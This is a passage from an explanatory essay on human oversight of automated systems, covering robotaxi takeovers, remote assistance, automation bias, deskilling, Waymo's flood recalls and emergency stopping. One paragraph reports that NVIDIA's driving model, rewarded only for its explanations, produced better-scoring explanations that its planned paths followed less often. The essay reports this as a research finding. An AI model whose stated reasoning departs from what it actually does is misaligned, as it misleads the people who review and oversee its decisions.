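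Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers also get worse if the request comes much too early, partly because drivers may treat it as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a margin.

### Air France 447

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows that a person can take control quickly without understanding the situation. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the co-pilot who was flying said he had the controls about a second after the autopilot disconnected. He then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The crew never identified the stall in the about four minutes before the aircraft hit the sea, although a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

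The captain was on a rest break when the autopilot disconnected. He returned about a minute and a half later, when the aircraft was already falling. The stall warning made the problem harder to understand. It stopped when the measured airspeed became too low for the computer to treat as valid, and started again when the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The airspeed sensors had failed for less than a minute.

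Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. Pilots need to practise such skills, and the practice has to include surprise. Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams (2013) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that they handled emergencies well when these were presented as in training, but less reliably when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) found that pilots who had practised with unpredictable and varied scenarios did better in a surprise test than pilots who had practised the same skills predictably.

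Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of specific responses. When a failure leaves only a few seconds to respond, she thought no amount of training would be enough and the response had to be automatic. If engineers couldn't make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

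### Advising from a distance

A remote assistant has some advantages over a driver called back to the wheel. The car has usually stopped, and the assistant can rewind the video. But the assistant can't feel the car move or turn around to look, and joins with no memory of the trip. The experiment by Lu and colleagues resembles this job more than driving, since its participants also watched traffic on a monitor without useful sound. If assistants are no quicker than those participants, they need at least seven seconds to grasp the layout of a busy road, far longer than the signal delay.

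Someone who answers within a few seconds must therefore rely on part of the scene, and the question largely determines which part. In a 2013 experiment by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small lumps. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average lump, and 20 of the radiologists didn't report it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

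In the same way, an assistant asked which lane the cones block might overlook a worker stepping out from behind them. A broader question, such as "What is happening here?", encourages a wider search but takes longer to answer. The extra time is probably worth it for risky manoeuvres. Each question should also cover only one thing, unlike the one about the school bus.

Limits on workload protect that time. Missy Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) had people supervise simulated missiles in flight and found that performance fell significantly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, a company needs spare agents even when there is no queue. Requests did queue during the San Francisco blackout, so agents would have gone straight from one to the next.

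Having too little work also causes problems, and some aids meant to help people add to their workload. Bainbridge cites a study in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer.

### Approving a machine's decisions

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

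The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Adding the AI improved on people's performance by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but adding people reduced the AI's performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

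This creates a difficulty for tail events. The machine may be much better overall while the person is better in the rare cases, so the person helps only by noticing which cases those are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 decisions involve tail events. The machine gets 60% of these wrong and the person 20%. In the other 9,900 cases, the machine gets 0.1% wrong and the person 2%. These are the expected numbers of errors:

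| Who decides | Errors |
|---|---|
| The machine | 70 |
| The person | 218 |
| The person in every tail event, the machine otherwise | 30 |
| The person in half the tail events and 5% of ordinary cases | 59 |
| The person in half the tail events and 20% of ordinary cases | 88 |

The person has the same skill at the task and the same ability to catch tail events in both of the last two rows. The rows differ in how often the person overrules the machine when nothing is wrong, and that difference turns an improvement into a loss. With these numbers, the person must step in about five times as often in tail events as in ordinary cases to break even. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since come to outperform people at many more tasks, which makes this situation more common.

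People can also fail to overrule the machine when they should. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. These are the shares of scans that the radiologists classified correctly:

| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
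|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these scans wrong after a bad suggestion. They were working in an experiment and might have taken more care in a clinic.

One remedy for over-reliance is to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when the design made them think first than when it simply explained the suggestions, but they liked the most effective designs least. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested a similar approach with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

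Asking the person first therefore makes their judgement more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. It suits cases where a disagreement leads to a safe delay or a third opinion. If the person has the final say, it may lead them to reject more good advice.

### Losing the skill to step in

These remedies assume that the person still knows how to do the task. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

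The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and the periods before and after were only three months long. The study gives reason to worry about deskilling but doesn't prove it, because it wasn't a randomised trial. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have had a heavier workload in the second.

Different skills also fade at different rates. In a 2014 simulator study, Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots who seldom flew by hand could mostly still control the aircraft and scan the instruments, but had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising instrument failures. If the same is true of other jobs, a backup will lose the ability to work out what is wrong sooner than the ability to handle the controls.

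Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Parasuraman and colleagues reported some supporting evidence from monitoring in 1996, when they found that people became better at catching an automatic system's failures after briefly doing its task themselves. A clinic could keep its doctors in practice by switching the AI off for some examinations, but if the AI finds growths that doctors miss, some of those patients' growths could go undetected. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this, provided the recordings include the rare cases for which the clinic needs a doctor.

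## Ways to rely less on a human backup

Recorded practice can keep a human backup sharp, but it would be better if cars needed the backup less often. Developers can add rare scenes to the training data, use models that reason about unfamiliar ones, or keep cars out of difficult conditions. They can also improve what a car does when it can't continue.

### Finding rare scenes and generating more

A search of driving logs works best for events that someone has thought to describe. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a tool called Meteor that starts from the driving system's own failures instead:

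1. It finds a failure in the recordings, such as an obstacle the system did not detect.
2. It proposes a cause, for example that the system gives too little weight to small, low objects that blend into the road.
3. It searches for other scenes that fit this explanation and checks whether the system fails there too.
4. If so, it selects the best of those scenes as training data.

A companion tool, Genario, recreates the failure as a synthetic scene and varies the obstacle, the lighting and the weather.

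Nobody has to imagine the event in advance, but the failure must already be in the logs. Meteor also ignores combinations of conditions so rare that they will essentially never recur. Ignoring them is a sensible use of effort, but if the tail is heavy, they could together account for much of the remaining risk. Mobileye gives no figures for how much either tool has improved its driving systems.

Learned simulators can produce scenes that no car in the fleet has recorded. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced one built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a large and varied collection of videos. An engineer can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road, or send the simulated car down a different route from the recorded one. The simulator then generates matching camera images and lidar data (distances measured with lasers). Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant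 and a flooded cul-de-sac.

A simulator trained only on a fleet's recordings shares their gaps. If the missing mass is 2%, a billion simulated miles based on the same recordings will leave it at about 2%. The simulator can still help with events that were recorded once or twice, by generating variations of them. The videos Genie 3 was trained on fill some of the gaps, since many people have filmed elephants. But Waymo's simulator has to infer what an elephant looks like to the car's lidar, probably without a real recording to check against. Behaviour is even harder to simulate, because a simulated police officer with slightly wrong gestures would train the car to respond incorrectly.

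Waymo's announcement doesn't say how much the simulator has improved its cars' driving, and simulating a hazard doesn't mean the cars can handle it. The Next Web reports that on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected water on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in anyway, and the water swept it into a creek. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) quotes the recall documents, which say that on faster roads the cars "may slow but not stop" for such water. More pictures of floods would not have been enough to fix this, because the car had already detected the water and responded wrongly.

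### Driving models that reason

A model trained on text and images may recognize a road crew even if its driving data included none. Vision-language-action models extend such a model so that it also produces driving actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes them as particularly promising for rare and ambiguous scenes.

The chip company NVIDIA tested the idea in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). Its model looks at camera images, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and then plans a path for the next six seconds. NVIDIA compared it with a version trained to plan paths without explanations:

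| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Path error, ordinary scenes | 0.83 m | 0.79 m |
| Path error, challenging scenes | 0.99 m | 0.87 m |
| Simulated scenes in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Simulated scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |

Reasoning reduced the path error by about 5% in ordinary scenes and 12% in challenging ones. The path error is the average distance between the real car's path and the closest of six predicted paths. The simulation had only 75 scenes of 20 seconds each, so the result for leaving the road is suggestive but not conclusive. The difference in close encounters amounts to about one scene.

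The simulator also limited what the test could show. Other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. NVIDIA excluded events in which the car strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded route, because the simulated images become less reliable beyond that distance. In a real emergency, the right response might well take the car that far off its route.

The written reasoning can be wrong, or the car may not follow it. An early version of the model described a construction site as ordinary driving and overlooked the barriers. When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for better explanations, the explanations' average score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of cases in which the planned path matched the explanation fell from 62% to 53%. Rewarding consistency as well raised that share to 85%. So an assistant who reads a sensible explanation can't assume the car will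 act on it.

Reasoning also takes time. In road tests, Alpamayo-R1 needed 99 milliseconds to produce a plan, and a car at 65 mph travels about 3 metres in that time. Larger models tend to be slower, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that even a correct decision can come too late if a pedestrian suddenly steps out. Some designs therefore use a fast system for immediate control and a slower one for reasoning.

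*Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026) suggests using NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters, as an offline teacher for smaller models that can run in a car. NVIDIA doesn't report how much of the larger model's ability the smaller ones retain. The larger model's gains look modest so far. NVIDIA reports that it scored 1.50 ± 0.13 for driving on 913 simulated scenes, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for a smaller predecessor, so the difference could be chance. Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 on a test of reasoning about driving scenes, below the 0.502 of GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model. Broad knowledge seems to help a lot with this kind of reasoning, but the models that have the most are too large to run in a car.

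Vision-language models may not yet solve the problem of the officer at the red light either. *When Stopping Fails* cites research in which they struggled to interpret pedestrians' moving gestures.

### Keeping cars out of difficult conditions

A company can also narrow the operational design domain so that its cars meet fewer unfamiliar situations. Waymo did this after the flood in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix for 3,791 vehicles.

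A month later, on 20 May, another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. The Next Web reports that the flooding began before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning. Atlanta was inside the permitted area, but conditions there changed faster than the information Waymo used to set its limits.

Waymo then restricted its service much more broadly. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio in late April. By 25 May, service was suspended in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo also suspended freeway trips in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami because of the problems with construction zones. Freeway service returned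 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix after a two-month pause, according to Newsradio WOOD's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026).

Whether a restriction is worth this price depends on how concentrated the danger is. Suppose the excluded conditions make up a share t of all driving and a share s of dangerous surprises. The rate of surprises per mile is then multiplied by

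(1 − s) / (1 − t)

If heavy rain accounts for 2% of driving and 30% of surprises, excluding it cuts the rate of surprises by 29%. If it accounts for only 2% of surprises, the company gives up 2% of its driving without lowering the rate. Restrictions therefore suit hazards that companies can link to a place or a forecast, but they do little about police officers, who can turn up at any junction.

With better information, a company can restrict its cars less. *When Stopping Fails* describes the Work Zone Data Exchange, a US government initiative that publishes lane closures and detours in a form that software can read. It could have helped with the planned freeway closures that Waymo cars drove into in spring 2026, because a car with accurate data can avoid such a closure without recognising any cones. But coverage is still limited because it depends on local agencies taking part, and the data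 can't include a lane that police closed a minute ago after a crash.

### When stopping causes harm

Wherever a car is allowed to drive, it will sometimes have to stop because it can't continue. Stopping reduces the risk of a collision only if surrounding traffic can cope with a stationary car. *When Stopping Fails* collects cases where it couldn't. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in traffic lanes in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. During a storm in Austin, several cars pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including near a ramp. The paper notes that companies and public bodies report such incidents inconsistently, so the cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

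Even the braking can be dangerous. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes hard in its lane while another follows at the same speed, one second (about 14 metres) behind. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, their car needs 21 metres more to stop, so it hits the car in front. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) cite their earlier simulations, in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line. They judged this response unsafe under their assumptions.

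Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, wants the industry to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car should arguably count as Level 3 instead of Level 4 if it waits for remote assistance by pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not. A Level 4 car is supposed to cope without relying on anyone, including a remote assistant.

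Smith's test works well for the San Francisco blackout, since a competent driver would treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and carry on. But a rule that cars must always clear the lane would be dangerous, because sometimes a car should stay where it has stopped. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

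Smith also points out that robotaxis sometimes block one another. Answering their requests for help one by one may then achieve little, because some cars can't move until others have. Companies would need to plan for the whole fleet, and for a power cut that also takes down the wireless network.

### Getting moving again

After an automated car stops, someone or something has to decide whether it can continue. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons it might stop, from flash ice to a passenger interfering with the controls. The car can then rejoin traffic, stay where it is, or creep to a safer place. Each option can be the most dangerous in some circumstances. For example, rejoining fast traffic from a hard shoulder may be riskier than waiting there.

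To restart without help, a car has to confirm that whatever made it stop is gone. That may be fairly easy if it stopped because of heavy rain, but it is much harder if a camera failed, because the car may need that camera to check. A remote operator has a similar problem, since most of their information also comes from the car.

Rules differ on whether a car may decide for itself to resume driving after a stop. Kröger and Brettin explain that EU regulation accepts either the car's own checks or an operator's confirmation, while the international standard ISO 23793-1 always requires a person to be involved. They think cars could technically learn to do more of this themselves, perhaps all of it, but that outside help seems indispensable while such cars are being introduced. They based their conclusions on working through five causes of stopping with a small group of experts, rather than on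 tests of cars. The study covers only privately used cars, and they expect fleets to raise more problems, such as too little space when several cars need the same hard shoulder.

### A separate system for emergencies

The main driving system may be the reason a car has to stop. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain and gets help from a remote operator. If the connection fails halfway through, the car is left with a main system that wasn't designed to drive there. They propose a separate system used only to bring the car to a suitable stop. The car could then go only where that system works, even with a person helping.

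This turns stopping ability into a limit on where and how fast the car may drive. Suppose the emergency system takes half a second to respond, brakes at 5 m/s² and can see d metres of clear road ahead. The car's speed v, in metres per second, must then satisfy

0.5 · v + v²/10 ≤ d

With 40 metres of visibility, the highest safe speed is about 64 km/h. If fog cuts visibility to 20 metres, the safe speed falls to about 43 km/h. The calculation assumes that nothing moves into the clear stretch of road ahead, and keeping to these speeds doesn't protect the car from a driver following too closely.

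The Uber crash in Tempe provides some evidence for using a separate system. In Volvo's simulations, the emergency braking that Uber had switched off usually prevented the collision, and it could help without classifying the woman as a pedestrian or a bicycle.

A second system helps much less if it fails for the same reasons as the first. If each fails in one emergency in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in one in a million. If the failures have a correlation of only 0.05, both fail in about 51 in a million, by the same formula used for a car and a human assistant. Kröger and Brettin cite the nuclear industry, which found that adding identical backups was not enough and called for different designs, such as different diesel engines for emergency power. The two systems in a car could use different sensors and separately written software.

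Simple checks also have to avoid false alarms. A rule to stop for any standing water would have kept the car in San Antonio out of the flood, but it would also make cars stop for puddles on fast roads with traffic behind them. An emergency system that can only brake and pull over can prevent a crash, but it can't work out what a police officer wants, so the car may still need a person afterwards.

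### Fewer requests or different ones

Training on rare scenes can reduce requests for human help, at least in situations that recur. Motional's remote staff now deal with a much smaller share of unusual stationary obstacles than in 2022. But the remaining requests are likely to be stranger, so each may take longer, and staff get less practice with ordinary ones. Reasoning models could eliminate many of the strange requests too. But they could also fail to request help when they are confidently wrong, so a company should count a fall in requests as progress only if its cars aren't making more mistakes.

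When a company narrows the domain its cars drive in, the cars no longer ask people for help in the excluded conditions. People instead decide when to close a road or a city to the cars, which suits them better than answering a car within seconds. According to the recall report published by NHTSA (2026), Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the freeway problem on 1 June, asked for more information and decided on a recall a week later. The board could take that week because a committee had already restricted freeway driving.

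Safe stopping and emergency systems mostly change the kind of request. A car on a hard shoulder can wait several minutes for an answer without blocking anyone, which would have eased the queue in San Francisco. But a stop can turn a quick question into a long job. Suppose a company receives 100 requests a day that take 30 seconds each, or 50 minutes of work. New software cuts these to ten, but five cars a day now stop and need 20 minutes of help each. Total requests fall by 85%, but the work more than doubles to 105 minutes.
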